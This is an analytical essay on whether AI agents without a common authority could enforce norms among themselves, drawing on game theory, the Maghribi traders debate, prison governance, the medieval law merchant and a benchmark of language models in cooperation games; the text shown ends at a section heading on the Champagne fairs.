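# What legal orders without a state suggest about norm enforcement among AI agents

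## Law without a state, and AI agents without a common authority

A legal order is a set of rules in use in a population, together with some means of getting people to follow them. In most countries today the state makes the rules through parliaments, applies them through courts and enforces them through police. Many populations have kept rules about property, contracts and disputes with no state at all, or under several authorities, none of them supreme. Anthropologists, economists and legal historians have studied these cases for more than a century and still disagree about how well they worked.

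AI agents, which are software systems that use a language model to plan and act, have begun to run errands and make purchases on the open internet, where they may meet other agents with which they share no authority or agreed rules. Could such agents keep rules among themselves using the methods that stateless populations used? To answer that, we first need to know what it takes to enforce a rule.

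### Norms, conventions and laws

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a population expect one another to follow and penalise one another for breaking. A sanction is the penalty they impose, such as exclusion, a fine or retaliation. In *Non-Legal Sanctions*, a survey of the economic literature, Panther (1998) notes that sociologists usually count rewards as sanctions too, and that some theorists call any prescription a norm, even if there is no penalty for breaking it. The narrower definitions suit a study of enforcement.

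Some rules need no penalty. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who picks the left will probably crash, so nobody has to punish the mistake. Panther uses "convention" only for rules like this, which no one gains by breaking even if everyone else carries on as before.

The distinction is easy to lose in research on AI. Ashery and colleagues showed that groups of language-model agents can settle on shared conventions with no central direction. But an agent gains nothing by departing from a convention, so the result is little evidence of self-government where agents would gain by breaking the rules. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that the experiment had only two competing conventions and otherwise homogeneous agents.

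*The Thin Boundary Between Custom and Law* (Zdybel, 2026) describes two traditions of defining law. For the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, law is the command of a sovereign backed by a threat, which makes "law without a state" close to a contradiction. A later tradition, which draws on the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, defines law by the presence of a recognised third party that declares what the rules are and whether someone has broken them, regardless of who then applies the force. Only the second definition leaves anything to investigate, so "law" here means rules with a recognised interpreter, whoever enforces them.

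Two of Zdybel's examples show the difference between law and norms. The Yurok, a Native American people, had law without a state by Hart's test, because they had well-established public procedures for judging a dispute, after which the wronged side did its own enforcing. The Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia had only norms by the same test. As the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described them in 1926, the disputants met with friends and relatives and harangued one another, and no third party pronounced a sentence. Islanders who thought someone had done wrong stopped sharing food or working with him.

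### Who does the enforcing

Four kinds of enforcer recur in this literature: the wrongdoer's own conscience, the injured party, the community and an official. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (Posner and Rasmusen, 1999) gives everyday examples of the first three. A thief who is sure of never being caught feels guilty anyway. A husband divorces his wife when he discovers her adultery. In a community that frowns on divorce, neighbours stop inviting a divorced man to dinner. This last example is a case of multilateral punishment, in which people other than the injured party refuse to deal with the offender. Officials differ from the other three because enforcement is their job and taxes can pay for it.

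Posner and Rasmusen use a small model to show how a conscience can benefit the person who has it. An employer would pay a young woman 40 for work worth 50, but once hired she could steal 30 without detection. With no conscience she would steal, because she would end up with 70 instead of 40. The employer foresees a loss of 20 and does not hire her. Now suppose her parents have brought her up so that the guilt from stealing would be worse for her than losing 30. She would not steal, so the employer gains 10 by hiring her. She gets the job, and she never feels the guilt because she doesn't steal.

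The model assumes that the employer can see how the applicant was brought up, which is a problem when applying it to AI agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older multi-agent systems with those built on language models. In the older systems, "guardian" programs fined or excluded offenders, or the agents penalised one another. In the newer ones, training and instructions are supposed to prevent breaches, which is enforcement by something like conscience. An agent that cannot tell how a stranger's agent was trained is like an employer who knows nothing of the applicant's upbringing, and in the model a sensible employer does not hire that applicant.

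When a community enforces a norm by shunning a cheat, its members give up whatever dealings they would have had with him, and no tax compensates them. They also have to hear about the offence first. Panther adds that, whether the community or the injured party does the enforcing, the wrongdoer must value something that others are free to withhold, such as future business or their company. Short of violence, neither can do much to someone who has nothing of that sort to lose.

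### Stateless and polycentric orders

A stateless order is a set of working rules in a population where no institution holds a monopoly of force. The Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of the upper Nile, are a standard example. Zdybel, drawing on earlier anthropologists, reports that they had no chiefs, courts or village headmen who could decide a dispute. So-called leopard-skin chiefs only mediated between feuding groups.

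In a polycentric order, several authorities that make decisions independently operate in one domain, and a state may or may not be among them. The term became standard in political science through work on American cities. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom recalls that he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren proposed in 1961 to treat a metropolitan area, with its many separate local governments, as a single system with many centres of decision. Their definition required only that the centres be formally independent. They considered whether the centres actually act independently to be "an empirical question in particular cases" (quoted in McGinnis).

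Polycentric systems often operate under shared rules or central institutions. The 1961 definition, quoted in *Polycentrism*, allows the centres to turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", and *Polycentricity*, by Aligica and Tarko, includes an overarching set of rules in the concept. So the success of an American metropolitan area backed by state and federal courts is weak evidence that such courts are unnecessary.

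An order can also be both stateless and polycentric, as relations between countries are today. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority. By Zdybel's count, 74 states, fewer than 40 per cent of the total, had accepted it in advance by late 2024. The United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among them.

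### The cheating game

A simple game isolates the problem that every enforcement device has to solve. Two traders exchange goods by post, and each can send what they promised (cooperate) or send junk (cheat). The first number in each cell is the row trader's payoff, and the second is the column trader's.

| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Cheat** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

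Suppose the traders will meet only once. If one trader cooperates, the other gets 3 by cheating and 2 by cooperating. If one cheats, the other gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. Cheating is better either way, so two self-interested traders both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A game with payoffs in this order is called a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to experiments that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

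Now suppose the same two traders meet repeatedly. After each round, they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both use permanent retaliation, which means they cooperate until someone cheats, then cheat in every later round.

A trader who keeps cooperating can expect 2 in every round for as long as the game lasts:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

A trader who cheats now gets 3 at once and 1 in every round after that:

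3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or **δ ≥ 1/2**.

Compared with honesty, cheating gains a trader 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it has no overall advantage when the traders can expect at least one more round. At δ = 0.9 they can expect nine more, and honesty yields 20 and cheating 12. The threat of permanent cheating is credible because, once one trader has turned to it, the other gets 1 per round by cheating back and nothing by forgiving.

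The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If a lone cheat could get 11 instead of 3 from one deal, δ would have to reach 0.9. A long history of successful small trades is therefore poor protection against cheating on a very large one.

The calculation doesn't show that traders will stay honest when they know which round is the last. Rasmusen (2005) explains why in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter that derives the same threshold of one half from different payoffs. If there are 20 rounds, nobody can punish cheating in round 20, so both traders cheat then. Being honest in round 19 therefore can't affect what happens in round 20, so they cheat in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A constant chance of ending doesn't have this effect, however likely the game is to be over by a given date, because another round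 is always possible.

The other result is the folk theorem. When δ is high enough, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone, but so is almost any other pattern, including permanent cheating. Meeting the threshold therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Language models have not always behaved as the theory predicts from δ. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, a July 2025 paper on models now well out of date, reports on repeated games of this kind in which the chance of a match ending after any round was 10 per cent, 25 per cent or, in one test, 75 per cent (a δ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. It became less forgiving as the expected length of a match fell, and at 75 per cent it simply cheated. OpenAI's model did the opposite. After cheating successfully, it returned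 to cooperation 33 per cent of the time at first, and 56 per cent of the time when matches were likely to be shorter.

### Agents, principals and three tiers of governance

The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government in August 2026. The report defines an agent as a system that repeats a loop in which it plans a step, acts through the tools available to it and observes the result. A chatbot that only answers a question is not an agent in this sense.

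An agent acts for a principal, which is a person or organisation. In the cheating game, the agent makes the moves but the principal would normally collect the payoffs, so a sanction can be directed at either. Reid and colleagues doubt that agents can be sanctioned, because their identities are transient and, in the researchers' view, dismissal and liability don't apply to them. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent.

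They sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least common governance that binds any two agents that meet.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation deploys every agent and can set the rules for all of them. A company's internal IT help desk is an example.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations accept a shared framework, which they have negotiated or which a mediating party, such as a marketplace, has set. Each governs its own agents, and the framework binds them all.
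- **Open environments.** No central body governs the agents, and an agent may know nothing about its counterparty, including whether it is an AI. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary.

The tiers depend on where an organisation chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of what the agents can do. An organisation that enters an open environment can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions. Or it can let the agent operate more freely and join other organisations in voluntary standards and shared infrastructure, such as identity registries. Reid and colleagues call this second approach polycentric governance, and they judge the infrastructure "largely immature".

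Industry had some open-environment deployments in mid-2026, though they were still small. OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, let people run agents that checked in for flights and dealt with customer-service systems without a preset list of acceptable counterparties. Hermes, another open-source agent, followed in March. Microsoft built a personal agent called Scout on OpenClaw's technology and added administrative controls for companies.

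Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Reid and colleagues list these services under open environments, but the payments look closer to federated governance because the merchant and the banks on both sides can all recognise that an agent made the purchase, and they all belong to a card network with rules. An agent may find a seller in an open environment and still pay through an institution that has authority over both sides of the transaction.

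The principals behind these agents mostly live under governments and could in theory sue one another. But an open environment lacks any authority that both sides of an encounter can count on at a cost that makes sense for a small purchase. It therefore resembles a stateless order, though it is not stateless in the full sense that the Nuer were.

### The argument from stateless orders

The case for expecting AI agents to govern themselves can now be stated in steps.

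1. Some human populations sustained norms of property, contract and dispute resolution without a state.
2. They did so by identifiable devices, such as reputation, private judges, collective liability, graduated penalties, choice among authorities and escrow, each of which works only under certain conditions.
3. Populations of AI agents meet those conditions, or their designers can make them meet the conditions.
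4. Therefore populations of AI agents with no central authority could sustain such norms too.

The historical claim in step 1 needs checking case by case, partly because some of its best-known proponents have a stake in it. Zdybel distinguishes writers such as Bruce Benson and David Friedman, who advocate stateless institutions as efficient alternatives to the state, from others who only try to identify the fields where such institutions do better. The advocates may be right about the facts, but their enthusiasm is a reason to check the records behind a famous example.

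*AgentCity* (2026) proposes an economy of agents under smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. Thomas Hobbes held in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words, and *AgentCity* argues that code can provide "the sword without the sovereign". Code would do the punishing, but someone or something must still determine that a breach has occurred. That is easy when a payment fails to arrive and much harder when the complaint is that the work was bad.

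Lee and colleagues give a reason to doubt step 3. They argue that agents that meet across the internet through ad hoc channels, with no shared protocol, norms or way of settling disputes, do not form a society, however often they interact. They look to a platform to supply these by specifying how agents may deal with one another and penalising manipulation. But a platform with those powers is a common authority. If designers can meet the conditions only by installing one, the agents have moved into the federated tier, and we can conclude nothing about populations without a central authority. The argument needs the conditions to hold, or to be achievable, without anyone in charge. That requirement is hard to meet when agents are easy to copy and rename, and when the devices in question evolved among people.

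Even a sound argument would show only that agents could sustain norms, and those norms might be bad. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that norms that emerge among agents and are enforced informally across the population can become entrenched and exclude people. Posner and Rasmusen had similarly argued that human norms are hard to create and hard to get rid of once they exist.

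## Reputation and boycott among traders

Permanent retaliation keeps two traders honest only if they expect to deal with each other again. A trader who cheats a stranger and moves on has nothing to fear from that stranger, but under multilateral punishment he risks losing business with the whole community.

### How a boycott deters cheating

Now suppose the cheating game has the same payoffs, but each trader meets a new partner in every round. Everyone follows the rule of cooperating with a partner in good standing and cheating a partner they know has cheated someone in good standing. Word of a breach reaches the whole community with probability q, and otherwise reaches nobody.

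A trader who cheats gains 1 at once. If word gets out, he earns 1 instead of 2 in every later round, and he can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. If word does not get out, he loses nothing. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating when

q × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or **q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ**.

At δ = 0.8 a trader can expect four more rounds, so a q of 0.25 is enough. At δ = 0.6 he can expect only one and a half, and q has to reach 0.67. At δ = 0.5 q has to be 1, meaning that other traders hear of every instance of cheating, and at any lower δ even that will not keep a self-interested trader honest. The calculation also depends on accusations being true and on cheats being unable to come back under another name.

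These thresholds are probably too generous, because in practice news reaches only some people. Suppose each later partner has an independent chance q of having heard that a trader cheated. A trader who has cheated once might as well keep cheating, provided that further cheating doesn't make his record better known. He gets 3 from a partner who has not heard and 1 from a partner who has. An honest trader gets 2 every round, so honesty now holds only if q ≥ 1/(2δ), which is about 0.63 at δ = 0.8 and 0.83 at δ = 0.6.

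Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, worked out the general theory for players who keep changing partners. He proved a folk theorem that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each player carries a label, such as a good or bad reputation, that changes by a fixed rule. More surprisingly, he also showed that cooperation can survive even when players know only what has happened to them personally. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the strategies that make this possible as contagion. A victim starts cheating his later partners, they start cheating theirs, and the collapse eventually reaches the original cheat. That prospect deters him, but a single honest mistake would set off the same collapse, so it seems unlikely that anyone would choose to run a market this way.

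Ordinary reputation relies on a cheat's prospective partners learning of the breach, and they may be more or less likely to learn of it depending on their distance from the cheat. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, model traders as points on a circle, where distance can stand for geography, kinship or differences in skill. Distance affects how likely two traders are to meet, how likely each is to have heard about the other's past, and how much they gain by trading. If gains rise with distance, because people with different goods and skills have more to offer each other, gossip gives the least protection to the most valuable trades.

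### Why a bystander would refuse a cheat

A victim has an obvious reason to stop dealing with the person who cheated him, but why would a trader who lost nothing turn down the cheat's business?

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) restates the economic historian Avner Greif's explanation of why merchants avoid agents who have cheated others. In his model, merchants hire agents to handle their goods abroad. If every merchant believes that nobody will hire an agent who has cheated, such an agent has little future business to protect, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer than an agent with a clean record. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest. The argument works even if cheats have no worse characters than anyone else and nobody punishes merchants who hire them.

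Whether merchants boycott an agent who has cheated depends on what they expect one another to do. If they expect only the victim to stop hiring him, his prospects with everyone else are as good as before. He then has as much to lose by cheating again as any other agent, so the other merchants have no reason to refuse him. Whether merchants expect a boycott or not, they act in a way that proves the expectation correct. A community with perfect records of who cheated could therefore fail to boycott anyone.

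Greif's result also holds only when other things are equal. A cheat who charges less or knows the port better may still be worth hiring, and every merchant who hires him weakens the boycott. Game theorists call a person who leaves the punishing to others a second-order free rider. A community can respond by making it an offence to do business with a cheat, but then its members need to know whom a trader dealt with and what those partners had done before. If a record shows only that a trader cheated someone last month, members can't tell whether he is a swindler or was carrying out the boycott.

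Greif notes that a cheated merchant may also keep quiet when a court might award compensation, because an agent who still has work is more likely to pay. Masten and Prüfer find that courts can also undermine a boycott because some traders, with a court to fall back on, will deal with a known cheat they would otherwise have refused. In their model, community sanctions add to what courts can achieve, even though courts weaken those sanctions.

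A boycott can never cost a cheat more than his future business with the community is worth, whereas a court backed by state power may be able to impose a larger penalty. But members of a trade are usually better placed than a public official to tell whether a breach occurred.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case concerns the Maghribis, Jewish merchants of North African origin who traded across the Islamic Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Egypt who sent pepper to Sicily relied on an agent there to sell it and could not see the price the agent got. The agent could misreport the sale, neglect the goods or disappear with them.

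Greif argued from 1989 onwards that the Maghribis solved this problem by forming what he calls a coalition. Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) sets out its implicit terms. Members hired only other members as agents, paid them enough to make honesty worthwhile, and never hired an agent who had cheated a member. Cheating a known cheat did not count as cheating, and the rule for the game above makes the same exception.

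Greif's direct evidence is a handful of letters. Other Maghribis accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in the region would go into business with him. In Tunisia, people who owed Yaḥyā ben Mūsā money withheld it after a merchant in Fustat accused him of failing to hand over the proceeds of a sale.

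Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements, but it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. The traders also used the public legal system to enforce agreements with agents. In Edwards and Ogilvie's view, the traders combined reputation with law much as medieval European merchants did.

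The dispute is partly about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's letter to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, a hall or other place where people gather, and that the letter is mainly about reputation. He also points out that Yaḥyā's accuser had already appealed to the court several times without result. The accuser then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done unless the court settled the matter.

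Greif also finds that the sources his critics cite contain at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents that came before a Jewish court, and none that came before a Muslim one. The Jewish courts had little power to compel anyone without help from the community or the Muslim authorities. They awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. One merchant went to a Jewish court in 1085 over a partnership formed about ten years earlier, from which he had received neither accounts nor money.

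The shortage of lawsuits supports Greif's argument less than it first appears to. He says himself that how often an institution enforced contracts is a poor guide to its importance, since a court that deters cheating will also hear few cases. Likewise, we cannot infer from a few letters about ruined reputations how many other agents stayed honest because they feared a boycott.

Greif gives his side of the dispute on a web page, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*. He writes that Edwards and Ogilvie's 2008 draft called the legal system the Maghribis' main means of enforcing contracts, but that their published version says the evidence allows no sensible conclusion about how much the legal system mattered to agency relations. If he is right, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Greif has always accepted that the Maghribis used courts, and his critics accept that reputation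 helped enforce contracts.

Greif's better evidence is a comparison of the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who in his view relied more on courts and on retaliation by the victim alone. Under a boycott, an agent who also invests through other agents is safer to hire, because those agents can withhold his money if he cheats. Of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in the records, 71 per cent worked as both merchant and agent, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. About 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribi letters is about other traders' behaviour. Both facts fit punishment by the wider group of traders. But Genoa left tens of thousands of notarised contracts, while the Maghribi record consists mostly of letters, so some of the contrast may reflect which documents survived.

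Historians who know the letters well have tended to take a position between the two. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, argues that the business community did use reputation collectively to enforce agreements, though in a rather different way from the one Greif proposed. Bernstein quotes her later finding of no evidence that the community "ever excluded a full-fledged merchant, or had the power to do so". Greif told Bernstein that a complete boycott would not have been necessary. His point holds, because deterrence requires only that a cheat lose enough business. Abūn lost a great deal of business without being formally expelled, and he still struggled to find partners after clearing his name.

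Bernstein explains how reputation could work without a coalition. Using about 200 letters in English translation, she describes the Maghribis as a small-world network. Traders within each port had dense ties, and a smaller number of ties between ports linked any two traders in a few steps. News could have travelled far enough to deter cheating, even without a membership list or the power to expel anyone. She shows that this was possible but doesn't establish that it happened.

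The Maghribis are therefore reasonable evidence that reputation can provide much of the enforcement in long-distance trade when courts are slow and weak, but poor evidence that it can provide all of it. According to Greif, the courts made cheating public, helped to define what counted as cheating, registered agreements and settled some debts. The Jewish courts also had the state's authorisation. If AI agents had no such body, something else would have to do these jobs.

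### When the population grows

Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups, whose members can observe one another accurately, and that large groups have less information about past behaviour. Prisons allow a rough test of whether size matters. Skarbek (2016) points out in *Covenants without the Sword* that the defining features of a prison are the same everywhere, while the inmates and the quality of official governance vary. He argues that inmates create their own institutions when officials do not govern them well enough, and that the size and make-up of the prison population explain which kind they create. Some prisons rely on decentralised methods such as ostracism, and others on more centralised organisations, including gangs.

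California is the main American example. When its prison system was smaller, inmates lived by a "convict code" of informal rules. Gangs came to dominate as the prison population grew. In the Asterisk interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek compares California with South Carolina, which has far fewer prisoners and no dominant gangs. The social order in South Carolina's prisons looks much like California's old code.

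Inmates in either state cannot leave. If confinement keeps the chance of future dealings high in both, the large system's problem is more likely to be a low q than a low δ. In a small prison, a newcomer's record soon becomes common knowledge. In a large one, an inmate who knows nothing about a stranger can at least ask which gang he belongs to.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the smaller systems are also less racially segregated, and Skarbek's claim is about communities that are both big and diverse. He describes the pattern only as consistent with a causal effect. Still, in California another private order, with more hierarchy, replaced the code. So if reputation failed in a large population of AI agents, organisations powerful enough to impose their own rules might take its place.

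### A test with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reputation and other devices make AI agents cooperate. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in this report. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the three-player public goods game, each player is tempted to let the others contribute.

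Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8 and players saw the results of the past three rounds. The table gives average payoffs across all four games, not rates of cooperation. Payoffs are scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone cheats and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; one round only | 0.07 |
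| Reputation, richer histories | New partners each round; players also see how their partner's past partners had behaved | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple histories | New partners each round; players see only their partner's own past rounds | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same partner each round | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party choose their moves | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 |

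Reputation did better than no device at all, but it was the weakest of the four. A lack of news cannot be the reason, because every partner saw an accurate recent record every time, and at δ = 0.8 the simple condition requires only a one-in-four chance that news spreads. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these settings are enough to sustain cooperation among rational players.

When a partner had cheated in the previous round, the models cheated that partner 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record, which gives a self-interested agent little reason to earn a good reputation. In the first rounds of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, all except the Gemini models undercut or free-rode 50 to 100 per cent of the time.

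The models' written reasoning supports this. Under reputation, 58 per cent of it mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended or would do, and reciprocity did not appear as a reason. This looks like the second of Greif's two situations, in which records exist but nobody expects the rest of the community to act on them.

The average was lower with richer histories than with simple ones, although richer histories should help players tell a cheat from someone who was punishing one. The margins of error (±0.10 for richer histories and ±0.14 for simple ones) overlap, so the difference may be noise. In further runs of the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when players saw fewer past rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories poorly. Reputation also worked better when the chance of another round was lower, which is the opposite of what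 the theory predicts.

Developers have since released stronger models than these six, and these may do better under some of the mechanisms. GPT-4o, the oldest of the group, earned 0.24 under mediation, while Gemini with reasoning earned 0.87. There was no such pattern under reputation. With simple histories, Qwen, the cheapest model to run, earned the most (0.40) and Gemini without reasoning earned the least (0.20), though the margins of error are wide. These results don't suggest that greater capability alone would make reputation work.

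Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned higher payoffs. They began with equal shares of six models and let the more successful ones increase their share over 1,000 steps. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Selecting models for their own payoffs can therefore favour cooperation when a suitable mechanism is in place. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners there change every round and the results do not break down into match-ups between particular models. The simulation also included only six existing models, and an agent built to exploit the others might fare differently.

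The high scores for mediation and contracts show how well agents cooperate once someone has solved the enforcement problem. The agents proposed the terms and voted on them, but the experiment made those terms binding. A mediator always followed its published plan, and no player could withhold a payment it had agreed to. Even reputation relied on the researchers, who supplied a complete and truthful record. In a market, somebody would have to keep that record. Repetition needed only the players' memory of their own past rounds, but it protects only agents that keep meeting the same partner.

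## Judges without power to compel: the medieval law merchant

A boycott needs someone to collect, check and pass on news of who has cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed how a judge could do all this without the power to seize goods or jail anyone.

Their inspiration was the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, the commercial law that, on one influential account, medieval European merchants made and enforced themselves. They were thinking especially of the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. A merchant who found after a fair that he had bought bad cloth might win a judgment against the seller, but the seller could stay away from later fairs, so why would he pay? And if other merchants would punish him by refusing his business, why did they need a court?

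### A judge who keeps a record

The model is set up so that ordinary reputation can't deter cheating. No two traders ever meet twice, nothing a trader does can affect his future partners, even indirectly, and nobody knows a stranger's past. Without an institution, everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, and each round runs as follows.

1. Each trader may pay a fee to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who has asked.
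2. The two play the cheating game.
3. A trader who made a query may accuse his partner of cheating, at a further cost. A trader who made no query has no right to appeal.
4. The judge establishes the truth without error and awards damages to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him.
6. The judge puts any unpaid judgment on permanent record.

Traders with clean records check each other's records, trade honestly, appeal if cheated and pay any award against them. They refuse to trade with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who did not check the other trader's record.

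The third step addresses the second-order free-rider problem. Checking a partner's record helps to protect the whole market, so a selfish trader would rather leave it to others. But a trader who doesn't check cannot appeal to the judge, and his partner, who knows this, will cheat him. He therefore pays the fee for checking out of self-interest.

The record can be very short because it lists only unpaid judgments. A trader who refused to deal with a cheat has nothing against his name, so nobody mistakes him for a cheat. In the model, a cheat regains good standing by paying his damages. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) raises the broader question of when people should be able to operate with a "clean slate" and what they should have to do first.

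### When each step is worthwhile

Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the cheating game makes refusing to trade worth 0. Honest trade then earns each side 1, while a lone cheat earns 2 and his victim loses 1. Suppose a query costs k = 0.5, an appeal costs c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. Suppose also that paying an award costs the cheat P = 1.5, but half of this is lost before it reaches the victim, perhaps because the cheat has to sell assets at a bad price, so the victim receives J = 0.75.

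The last decision is whether to pay damages. A trader in good standing earns 1 − k = 0.5 in each later round and expects δ/(1 − δ) = 4 such rounds, so his good standing is worth 2 and he pays 1.5 to keep it. The victim foresees this, so he spends 0.5 on an appeal to receive 0.75. A would-be cheat foresees the appeal, so he won't take an extra 1 that will cost him 1.5 in damages. Finally, the query is worth making because it costs 0.5 and makes possible a trade worth 1.

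| Decision | Worthwhile if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the award | P ≤ (1 − k) × δ/(1 − δ) | 1.5 ≤ 2 |
| Appeal | J ≥ c | 0.75 ≥ 0.5 |
| Trade honestly | P ≥ extra gain from cheating | 1.5 ≥ 1 |
| Query | k ≤ gain from honest trade | 0.5 ≤ 1 |

The award therefore has to fall within a range. If it is too small, it deters nobody and victims don't bother to complain. It also has an upper limit, which a court with bailiffs would not face, because a cheat who owes too much will leave the market rather than pay. Victims then expect to collect nothing, so they don't complain either.

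With a query fee of 0.5, the lowest δ at which any award works is 2/3. If queries were free, it would be 1/2, the same threshold as for two traders who always deal with each other. So a judge could make strangers as trustworthy as lasting partners, but the fee here takes half the gains from every trade. When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for appeals or transfers. They only have to be cheap enough for the threat of using them to be believable.

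Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can work under much worse conditions. In their harshest example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit from a deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Honest trade is still sustainable with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

### A judge who takes bribes

So far the judge has been honest. Suppose instead that he demands a bribe from a trader with a clean record and threatens to report a made-up unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. The trader has no way to warn anyone else.

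Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which this threat fails. Every trader expects that if he pays once, the judge will return each time and take everything he could earn. A trader who has paid therefore has no future earnings to protect, and he does best by cheating today's partner and ignoring the judgment. In the example, that earns him 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, less the bribe. If he refuses to pay, he misses today's trade but keeps future earnings worth 2. So he refuses even a tiny bribe, and the judge loses a query fee and gains nothing.

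This defence requires more patience than the basic system. In the example, δ must be at least 0.75, so when δ is between 2/3 and 0.75, the system works only if something else keeps the judge honest.

Bribes from the guilty are harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it from his next partner, cheat that partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult problem they found in a preliminary analysis, and they don't solve it. The gap is serious because every other part of the system depends on a truthful record.

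### The case for a law made by merchants

Benson (2010) defines the law merchant as "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced" customary law. He says it governed nearly all commerce in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century.

The argument starts from the weakness of medieval governments. A town could not protect its merchants far from home or enforce a judgment against a foreigner who had left. According to *The Law Merchant and International Trade* (Leeson and Smith, 2011), the local authorities at fairs prevented violence but did not normally judge disputes between international traders. Merchants formed their own courts and applied their own law. People called these "dusty feet" courts because merchants arrived with dust on their feet.

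Merchants also had reasons to prefer such courts. According to an essay published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, delay was expensive for a travelling trader, and merchant courts saved time by hearing oral testimony and skipping formalities. Masten and Prüfer cite historians who found that most disputes ended within a day or two and that the courts generally allowed no appeal. The judges were experienced merchants who knew what a normal bargain looked like. A merchant who defied the judges risked losing the business of all other merchants.

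If this is right, the model describes something that worked across a continent for centuries. But the model is not independent evidence for the history, because Milgrom and colleagues took their account of how far the law merchant spread from an earlier article by Benson.

### Who ran the courts at the Champagne fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie, who also rejected Greif's account of the Maghribis, tested the law merchant story on its most famous example in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011). They concluded that "there were no private judges".

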